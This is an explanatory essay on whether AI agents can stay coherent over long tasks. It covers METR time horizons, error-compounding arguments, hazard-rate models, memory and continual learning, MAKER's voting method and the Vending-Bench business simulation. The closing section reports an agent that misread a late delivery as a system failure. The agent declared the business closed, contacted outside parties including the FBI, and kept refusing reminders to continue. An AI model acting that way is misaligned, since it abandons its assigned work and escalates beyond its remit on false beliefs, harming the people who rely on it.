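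On that definition no finite horizon is enough. A system with an 80% horizon of fifty years would not be an AGI, because its success rate would fall below 80% on longer tasks. Steady doubling always gives a finite horizon. If horizons start at one hour and double every six months, they reach about a million hours after ten years, which is more than 500 years of full-time work. To become infinite by some date, the horizon has to jump to infinity, or each doubling has to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. If each takes 20% less, they fit into 30 months.

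This is why Kwa and colleagues conclude that, if AGI ever arrives, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential. The argument gives no reason to think that AGI is coming or that growth will speed up soon. Someone who expected AGI at a one-month horizon should expect it later after accepting the argument, because a month is no longer enough. In the discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an online summary of the research, one of the researchers said they had written only one paragraph on this because a forecast would depend on guessing whether growth speeds up by 10% or 20% per doubling. In a later note, METR still called the argument "good" but said there was little data on how sharply the curve would bend.

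Whether the time horizon must become infinite also depends on which tasks count. Nobody completes a task longer than a working life, which is around 80,000 hours. A time horizon that started at one hour and doubled every six months would pass that point in a little over eight years. Only projects that outlast a career, and so need several people, require more. Ngo therefore treats the number of people as a separate variable. He uses "(t,n)-AGI" for a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t, and reserves "superintelligence" for something like a system that could beat all eight billion of us working for a year.

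People also fail at very long tasks, which a fixed success rate doesn't account for. METR measures a task's length by how long it took the people who finished it, so the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts as a seven-year task, though nearly everyone who attempted it failed. An AI system that succeeded at half of such tasks would be well ahead of human experts, but it could still have a finite horizon and so fail the test in the appendix. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares AI with the human success rate at each length. By this standard, an AI system can match people even if both become less reliable on longer tasks. This seems a fairer way to decide whether the system has general intelligence.

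Ngo could set the threshold at a one-year horizon, while Kwa and colleagues needed an infinite one, because of the premise that every longer project splits into sub-tasks of a year or less. If that is true, a system that does those sub-tasks reliably can do projects of any length, so its horizon would go directly from one year to infinity. If it is false, the system has to improve further to handle each greater length, and the critics can always point to a longer task.

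Some people reject the idea of an infinite horizon. A commenter on the AI Futures blog argued that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon must be finite too. That doesn't follow, since a person with enough paper can add numbers of any length by a method that fits on a page. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* has a better objection. If each step carries even a tiny risk of an error that the system can't recover from, the chance of finishing falls towards zero as the task gets longer. Checking reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. People have this weakness too, so a system could have it and still be as capable as we are.

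The essay also separates tasks that are hard from tasks that are merely long. METR's three-second example is picking out which of four files is a shell script, and its eight-hour example is making a financial program run thirty times faster. The longer task has many more steps but also requires much more skill. If agents fail at it because they lack the skill, better models could at some point do everything that people can, and the horizon would rise sharply. If agents fail because they make a mistake somewhere along the way, the author expects growth to stay exponential. The author finds it hard to tell which is holding agents back. METR's horizon could therefore rise mainly because models solve harder problems, while agents remain almost as likely as before to lose their place among 300 easy conference registrations.

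## The view that the fault lies in the agent's setup, or is beside the point

People who measure coherence by task length still attribute failures on long tasks to the model. Others blame the setup, arguing that engineers give capable models too little memory and poor harnesses. Still others say that working alone for weeks is a matter of autonomy, and that a system can be generally intelligent without it.

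### The comparison with amnesia

People also need outside help to finish long projects. They keep diaries, ask colleagues to remind them of decisions, and report to managers who notice when the work goes off course. A conference organiser who lost her calendar, her inbox and her assistant would soon make mistakes. An agent is in a similar position when its software replaces two weeks of emails with a one-page summary.

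Severe amnesia offers a more extreme comparison. The technology site gentic.news describes two well-known patients, Clive Wearing, a British musician with a memory span of about 30 seconds, and a man known as E.P., whom researchers studied for 14 years after a viral brain infection. E.P. could not tell them what he had done that morning. According to the site, people in this condition are alert and articulate, and can do tasks and hold a conversation for a few minutes. Neither man could have run a shop alone, yet it would be odd to say that they had no general intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubted that such deficits stop anyone from being generally intelligent.

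If the comparison holds, it counts against both versions of the argument from lost coherence. The constitutive version would exclude Wearing and E.P. from general intelligence, and so would the evidential version, since nearly all long tasks need memory.

One weakness of this comparison is that we know a lot about these patients apart from their amnesia. Wearing had a career as a conductor before his illness, so we can tell what he lost and what he kept. A language model has no earlier period of running long projects to compare with. The comparison shows that a bad memory is compatible with general intelligence, but not that an agent has everything else general intelligence requires.

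Another weakness of this view is that an agent may not know its memory is unreliable. A shopkeeper who knows she forgets things will count the stock before ordering more, and she'll look for a delivery before insisting that it has arrived. The Vending-Bench agent that mistook an order for a delivery didn't check. Overconfidence in a false belief explains that mistake better than forgetting does, and a notebook would help the agent only if it knew when to consult it.

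However, some people with amnesia have the same problem. Wearing wrote in his diary again and again that he had just woken up for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries because he didn't believe them. People with Korsakoff's syndrome often invent memories and accept them as real. So agents resemble some patients in this respect, but these patients need constant care and their illness has affected their judgement as well as their memory, so they are less clear examples of intact intelligence.

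There is little evidence on how well models know the state of their own memory. The forum post *my system denied having memories even though they were* describes a language model that denied having memories the software around it had supplied. This happened once in 88 cases, and the post calls it an anecdote. The model may have overlooked a passage at the end of a long prompt. It may also have taken "memory" to mean its own recollection, in which case the denial was true in a narrow sense, because the model itself keeps nothing between sessions.

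If missing memory is to blame, agents should do better with more of it, and Backlund and Petersson tested this by varying how much text the vending agent could see. Engineers can also make up for an agent's overconfidence, for example with software that checks the stock before every order, but then some of the competence belongs to the engineers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that current models depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. But employees also rely on procedures that other people designed, so some help of this kind can't be disqualifying. It matters more whether the agent can set up its own notes and checks for unfamiliar work, as a competent new employee usually can.

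### How *A Definition of AGI* scores memory

Hendrycks and colleagues give up to ten points for storing new long-term memories. A system can earn up to four for linking pieces of information, such as a face and a name, up to three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and up to three for exact recall. In the sample questions, the system has to recall, a day later, the name of someone it met or summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

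A harness that saved old conversations and searched them could answer many of these questions. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of one strength to make up for a serious weakness elsewhere. They say that filling a long context window with old material takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention. They also say that searching stored documents can't replace a memory that takes in experience and changes with it. Similarly, psychologists who test a patient's memory don't let the patient read from a notebook. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a person with severe amnesia would not meet the standard, and neither would an otherwise perfect machine with the same weakness.

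The score only partly supports the argument from lost coherence. Planning is worth a single point, which GPT-5 earned, and the sample task is to schedule a 14-day trip to three cities. No separate entry tests whether a system can carry out a plan over several weeks. The closest is a memory test in which the system must apply a user's rules and corrections consistently over time without a reminder. An agent that passed it would probably be less likely to fill an engineering conference with economists, but the test doesn't cover surprises or the system's own mistakes.

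Brett Reynolds doubts that a zero for memory should lower a system's score by only ten points. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), he asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent, and says that models use long context windows and retrieval to "fake persistence". That description is fair to the model but not to the whole system, which is like someone who forgets every appointment but still turns up on time because she reads her diary each morning.

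Stefano Natangelo, a doctor at the University of Milan, treats persistence as a separate question from ability. Natangelo (2025) proposes a test of whether a model remains the same conversational partner over time, not of how well it performs tasks. But two of the test's five requirements are that the model keep to a goal and correct its own errors, and the vending agents failed at their work partly because they did neither. Losing continuity may leave many abilities intact, but it also makes long tasks harder.

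### Autonomy as a decision

Morris and colleagues describe a separate autonomy scale with five levels, in which AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people may still prefer a lower one for a particular job. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) notes that these levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not how well it can direct itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise calls autonomy a design decision. Developers can make a capable agent stop regularly to ask for feedback, or let a much weaker one work alone on a simple task.

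How much autonomy an agent has and how it would perform without supervision are separate facts that people easily confuse. If a user tells the conference agent to ask for approval every evening, the agent has little autonomy, but we can't infer from the instruction what would happen without it. Hospitals similarly make surgeons confirm a patient's identity before operating, and nobody concludes from this that surgeons can't tell their patients apart.

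Loss of coherence is different, because the user did give the agent a high degree of autonomy and the agent lacked the ability to use it well. Grading performance separately from autonomy therefore doesn't excuse the failure. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, it is a failure of performance, because people can do the task and the agent can't.

How much one such task matters depends on how a scheme treats breadth. Morris and colleagues have only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced these with five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). An agent that was good at short work and bad at long projects would rank lower on this scale but still have some generality.

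### The Oracle of Delphi

The best-known defence of the idea that intelligence doesn't need autonomy is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026). They argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. Their evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest consists of revolutionary discoveries. They say today's leading models reach the first two, and that few humans reach the third. In an article for the university, Erika Johnson quotes Eddy Keming Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

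The essay responds to the charge that models lack agency. It accepts that they don't form their own goals, and that coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task, but argues that "intelligence does not require autonomy". The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that accurately answers any question it is asked, would be intelligent even though it never acts unprompted. People are both intelligent and autonomous, but the essay says we shouldn't equate the two, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

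Will Conner, who calls himself a novice on the subject, replied on Daily Nous that this doesn't answer the objection. He thinks general intelligence plausibly requires a system to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Pointing out that autonomy and intelligence are different doesn't show that a system can have general intelligence without autonomy. He also noticed that some of the essay's examples, such as a brain in a vat, are things people would call intelligent, while its conclusion is about *general* intelligence. Someone might likewise grant that the oracle is brilliant and still deny that its intelligence is general.

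The oracle example also addresses the wrong criticism. A critic who says that a model lacks agency may mean that it never sets its own goals, or that it can't stick to a goal somebody else has set. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* makes a related distinction when it says that METR's time horizons measure what a system can do after receiving instructions, not what it does on its own initiative. The agent in charge of the flood conference had a goal from the start, so the second criticism is the relevant one. An oracle that answers one question at a time never has to keep a goal through three weeks of distractions, so its success doesn't show that the ability is unnecessary.

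Chen, Belkin and colleagues could reply that intelligence doesn't require staying coherent over long tasks either. But they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that humans can do, and running a project is largely a cognitive task. They would have to argue that long projects are among the few exceptions that "almost all" permits, which is difficult because much of ordinary work consists of them. Their stronger point is that machines shouldn't be held to a higher standard than people, since no individual can do every cognitive task and many people are bad at managing projects.

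Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing partly in reply to the essay, say that the original idea of AGI included autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and that today's models lack persistent goals and struggle with reasoning over long periods. They cite no experiment on long tasks for this. Their better argument is that very different processes can produce the same output. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do so with pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. Good answers to short questions could mislead in a similar way, and a breakdown on a long task is one place where a difference in process might show.

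### Whether a model that cannot learn can be repaired from outside

Critics of the setup explanation say that a better harness would only hide the fault. Torrielli (2025) argues this in *AGI is not coming* about models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and using the model doesn't change them. Notes and retrieval put text back into the context window, but they don't change the model that reads it. Torrielli contrasts this with learning the saxophone, in which every note and every mistake alters the player's brain. He concludes that if AGI has to learn and adapt by itself in many fields, no amount of scaffolding will turn a model with fixed weights into AGI.

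People with amnesia often retain some capacity for continual learning, the ability to keep learning while working. They can get better at a physical skill with practice even though they don't remember practising. A model with fixed weights has less of this ability than Wearing did, which further limits the comparison.

Torrielli's conclusion depends on the assumption that learning has to take place in the weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues reject this assumption in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026). They agree that a general intelligence must update its knowledge, build up skills and retain memories from one session to the next. But they say that learning can also accumulate in memory files, libraries of skills that an agent has written for itself, and rules that it revises after feedback. On their view, what learns is the model together with its harness.

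Which side is right may depend on what the agent needs to learn. A hall's capacity or a caterer's new address fits on one line of a file, and an agent that reads the line is as well informed as one that remembers it. A skill like playing the saxophone can't be learned by reading a file. The understanding of lidar that Steven Byrnes doubted he could pass on in a few pages of notes is somewhere in between. A harness could plausibly make up for the conference agent's poor memory but give little help to an agent doing original research.

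Developers can also change the weights after the original training, but new training may damage what the model already knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The studies Hou and colleagues review disagree about how serious this is. In one, the damage grew with size among models of one to seven billion weights. Another found that some of the apparent loss was recoverable, and that leaving the lower layers unchanged largely prevented it. In a third, mixing a small amount of old data into the new training and adjusting the learning rate kept the damage close to negligible. These methods update a model in separate rounds of training, which Torrielli says is not the continuous learning he has in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something closer to it, a small module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience. If that worked, engineers would have added the missing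 ability to an existing kind of model, which Torrielli considers a category error.

Even a solution to continual learning might not give agents long-run coherence. The model in Ilya Sutskever's example kept alternating between two bugs even though its prompt contained a record of both. An agent that learned from every exchange could also drift faster. For example, it might learn that economists accept its invitations more often than engineers do, and invite more economists.

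## Whether small errors multiply over a long task

Critics who expect agents to keep failing at long tasks, however much the models improve, often rely on a simple calculation. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of success is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is about 37% for a task of 100 steps and 0.004% for a task of 1,000.

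Smaller error rates give better odds:

| Chance of an error at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The calculation shows that with a fixed error rate above zero, success becomes very unlikely once a task is long enough. But if the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, the agent can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the calculation doesn't permanently rule out any particular length.

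### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument that small errors multiply in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. He applied it to single answers rather than to agents. Today's language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token after another and can't go back to delete one. LeCun argued that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

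In social media posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. He wants a redesigned system that first searches for a good answer in an abstract form and then turns it into text. He again called auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

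The formula is correct for any process in which errors are independent and permanent. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether real systems make independent errors they can't recover from as an empirical question, especially for systems that work with a checker.

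The assumption that errors are permanent is the weaker of the two. Suppose a model writes that the conference hall holds 220 people, then rereads the owner's email and corrects the figure to 120. It couldn't delete the wrong number, but its final answer is right. The formula describes this model only if e counts just the errors that the model never repairs. Agents have a further chance to repair errors because they see the results of their actions.

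### What repair does to the calculation

If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 95% of them, only 0.05% of steps leave lasting damage. The agent then completes a 1,000-step task about 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repair. At 10,000 steps, its chance of success falls below 1%. Repair at this rate lets the agent handle tasks twenty times as long with the same chance of success.

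Checking can also do harm. If the same agent wrongly "corrects" one good step in every thousand, its chance of completing 1,000 steps drops from 61% to less than a quarter. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. A 95% repair rate is therefore easier to believe when a program prints an error message than when the agent has to notice the mistake itself.

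### Other assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task. An agent that checks 300 registrations at 99% accuracy has a 5% chance of getting all of them right, but on average it makes three mistakes, which an organiser might accept.

The argument that small errors multiply also assumes that errors fall at random. Suppose 100 agents each take 100 steps and make 100 errors between them, an error rate of 1%. If the errors fall at random, about 37 agents finish without one. If ten confused agents make ten errors each, the other 90 finish without one. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so we can't work out from it how many runs succeed.

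The basic calculation also leaves out one form of compounding error, in which early mistakes make later ones more likely. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 steps, reaching 1% for the last 100 steps of a 1,000-step task. The agent would then finish without an error 0.4% of the time, compared with 37% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%.

Multiplying small errors cannot by itself explain the failure of the robot agents that Wang and colleagues describe, which could move one block reliably but failed completely at three moves in sequence. A robot that succeeds at single moves 95% of the time should manage three in a row 86% of the time. Multiplication alone would bring the three-move success rate below 5% only if the robot failed at most single moves. The sequence itself must have added some difficulty, such as choosing the right order or noticing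 that a block had shifted.

### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied the multiplication argument to METR's measurements of how success falls with task length. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. As with radioactive decay, this gives each agent a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

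The model predicts how an agent's horizons relate to each other. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T₅₀). Setting this equal to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. A rough check is that three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance, succeed together 51% of the time.

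Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Newer models fit less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six of them, taken from METR's data file. The third column below shows the result of applying Ord's ratio to the published 50% horizon.

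| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon Ord's model predicts | Published 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

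Claude Opus 4.6 is furthest from the prediction, with a ratio of about 0.10. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures there imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which agrees with the table.

The mismatch counts against the critics, because Opus 4.6 does much better on long tasks than its short-task results would predict. If its failure rate were constant, its 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks would imply only 10% on 12-hour tasks, but METR's curve puts it at 50%.

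These figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for its 50% horizon and from 27 to 170 minutes for its 80% horizon. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gave that model an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. But Ord's model predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, and the gap is larger than that for all six models in the table. Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter.

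Part of the gap comes from how METR measures horizons. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also noisy. One rough correction for the noise gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Each adjustment brings the ratio closer to Ord's 0.32 without reaching it.

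### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change during a task. The rate is constant when the model's shape parameter, κ, is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls over time when κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI models keep a higher rate of random failure throughout.

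Ord accepted the result in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, close to the published ratio for most models in the table. Ord also noted that a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

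However, the failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on the easy ones, so the combined success rate falls quickly at first and then slowly. This invented agent has a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 43 minutes, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's.

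Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it is a general problem. A success curve of the kind METR uses, however precisely measured, cannot rule out that the failure rate rises within each task, because the curve mixes changes during a task with differences between tasks.

### Failures that repeat on the same tasks

Running an agent several times on the same task helps to show whether its failures are random or depend on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually launches six runs per task. If each run had an independent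 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

According to Zhao, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data had the same outcome on every run, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Much of an agent's failure is therefore specific to the task. The agent reaches something it can't do and fails there on every attempt, rather than making an unlucky slip somewhere in a long sequence. Short tasks can contain such obstacles too, though longer tasks have more places for them.

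Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the agent should succeed at both short attempts as often as it succeeds at the long one. If the rate rises during a task, the agent should succeed at both short attempts more often, because it never reaches the riskier second hour. In a preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría made a similar comparison with four attempts. At a constant rate, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the rate rises.

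Zhao's results are mixed. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, runs launched at different times suggested a rising failure rate. In the second release, this was true for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. When Zhao used only tasks whose lengths METR had measured by timing people, it was true for none of ten. No model in either release gave clear evidence of a falling rate. Zhao says AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, and the conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Zhao also points out that a rising rate could instead mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent.

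To choose between these explanations, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Wang and colleagues come close to this by lengthening a short task, either by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, such as extra permission checks on a computer, or by combining several independent tasks into one. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints became the dominant causes of failure, a change that a constant error rate per step would not predict. But their method usually makes tasks more complicated as well as longer, by adding sub-goals and branching decisions, so the change may be partly due to complexity.

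Theory is less developed than measurement. Of the 1,419 papers on long tasks that Chen and colleagues first collected, only ten dealt mainly with why agents fail over long runs, how reliability changes with length, or how to oversee agents. They had to run extra searches to find more work on these questions, and they leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### A million steps without an error

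*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that kept small errors from multiplying in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty discs. The researchers agreed with the critics that a model that has to get every step right will almost surely fail after enough steps, but their system, MAKER, completed the twenty-disc puzzle without a mistake.

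MAKER gives every move to a separate agent. *LEAD* (2026), a study of reasoning over many steps, uses a similar method in which the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. Earlier reasoning never enters the prompt, so a confused passage at step 400 can't mislead the model at step 401.

A wrong move would still pass a bad position to the next agent, so MAKER also takes votes. Several calls to a model answer the same question. The software discards responses with warning signs and accepts the first answer to lead its rivals by a set number of votes, k. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, the calls are independent, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the wrong answer wins is about 1 in 99^k. With k = 3, MAKER solves the whole puzzle 34% of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds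 99% of the time but needs at least four calls per move, or more than four million in all. Raising k by one makes an error 99 times rarer, so the number of calls per step rises slowly as the task gets longer.

This is a strong reply to the claim that exponential decay makes long tasks impossible for autoregressive models. LeCun could answer that splitting and voting amount to the major redesign he asked for, although the underlying model still writes one token at a time.

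The puzzle is also unusually well suited to the method. The number of moves can be calculated in advance, and a known procedure gives the best move from every position. A few lines of text describe the whole situation, which changes only when the player moves. Mistakes are easy to define. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), another study that uses the puzzle, counts only three errors: moving a disc that isn't on top, putting a disc on a smaller one, and returning a disc to the same peg. It also acknowledges that classical algorithms can solve the puzzle without a language model.

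Organising the flood conference differs in most of these respects. Nobody can list the steps before starting. If five model calls suggest five good speakers, there is no majority answer to accept. An agent that sees only the next invitation can't notice drift, so removing the history would prevent one kind of error and cause another.

Voting also needs errors to vary between calls. GPT-5 failed on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so a vote among those attempts would have chosen a failure. Splitting such a task into smaller pieces might help if the failures came from slips that could happen anywhere, but if the model couldn't do one of the pieces, all the votes on that piece could agree and still be wrong.

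## What goes wrong when models run simulated businesses

Voting works well on the Towers of Hanoi because software can check every move against the rules. A small business has no list of correct moves, but most of its daily jobs are easy, so it is a good test of whether an agent can keep doing easy work for a long time. The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, the simulated business in which an agent tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published it in February 2025. The models they tested are now out of date, and the company has replaced the test with a harder one, but the 2025 runs still show clearly how an agent can fail at work it is able to do.

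### How the first Vending-Bench worked

The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. It had to find wholesalers with a web search, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. For physical jobs, such as moving stock from storage into the machine, it gave written instructions to a helper agent, which stood in for a human worker. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent could skip to the next morning, when it received any new email and a report of what customers had bought.

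GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated the suppliers. When the agent wrote to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o based its reply on public information about that company. A formula determined how much customers bought. For each product, GPT-4o set a normal price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, charging 10% above the normal price would cut sales by about 20%. The software then adjusted sales for the weather, season, day of the week and variety of goods on offer, and added random variation.

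Backlund and Petersson kept the harness simple, partly to avoid favouring particular models. At each step the model saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. It could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases with no size limit, but it had to decide what to save and when to look it up. A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The final score was the agent's net worth, which counted its cash, the money still in the machine and any unsold stock at its wholesale price.

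Each model had five runs. One person also played for five hours through a chat window, with no information beyond what the models received.

### What the scores showed

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 |
| Person (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67, still selling at the end |
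| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than any other player, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500, and in its worst run it sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini earned much less on average but made a profit in four of its five runs.

Net worth understates how bad a failed run is, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day. Claude's worst result is exactly the starting money minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o sold 258 items per run on average but finished with less money because it traded at a loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, ended with an average above $500, although four of its five runs failed within a few days without a single sale and one good run supplied all the profit. The averages alone make it look better at running a business than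 GPT-4o, when mostly it had stopped sooner.

The human result is also hard to interpret. The person got through 67 simulated days in five hours, while o3-mini's longest run reached 222. Profit per day of trading works out to about $5.10 for the person, close to o3-mini's $4.70 and well below Claude's $16.80. The person tried to negotiate and bought a wide range of goods to find out what sold but, unlike Claude, didn't notice that sales rose on certain days.

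When asked, the person thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they played. Backlund and Petersson find this plausible, and so do I, since someone who has worked out how to restock the machine is unlikely to forget. But this is one player's guess about runs that never took place. Even five runs are too few to measure how often an agent derails. An agent that derails in one run out of five has a 33% chance of getting through five runs without derailing.

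### A delivery that had not arrived

The run that ended with the agent contacting the FBI began with an ordinary order, which the supplier confirmed by email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the helper found nothing in storage and reported an error.

The agent had also misread the rules. It thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee, and it still had nearly all its money. Wrongly believing that the system had a fault and the business faced a deadline, it searched the web for emergency contacts, wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical failure, and at message 245 gave formal notice that the business was closing. The simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 fee continued.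 By message 359 the agent was reporting the fee to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center as an automated financial crime.

Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the software sent it a standard reminder to carry on with its mission. The agent replied that the business was dead and was now a matter for the police. It later claimed that under the laws of physics the business could not exist, and its last message was empty. The run ended after 1,076 messages, about two-thirds of which came after the report to the FBI. Only about 18 days had passed in the simulation.

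The agent could have saved the run by using its tool to check the goods in storage again that evening, when it would have found its order. Waiting for the email that announced the delivery would also have worked.

The agent compounded its error by treating the mistake in each message as fact in the next. It was still working on the same project, and the decisive mistakes came early, before message 200, when even a modest programming job might still be under way. A short test that included a late delivery could have caught the same fault. The longer run also showed that the agent didn't recover, even with hundreds of messages in which to do so.

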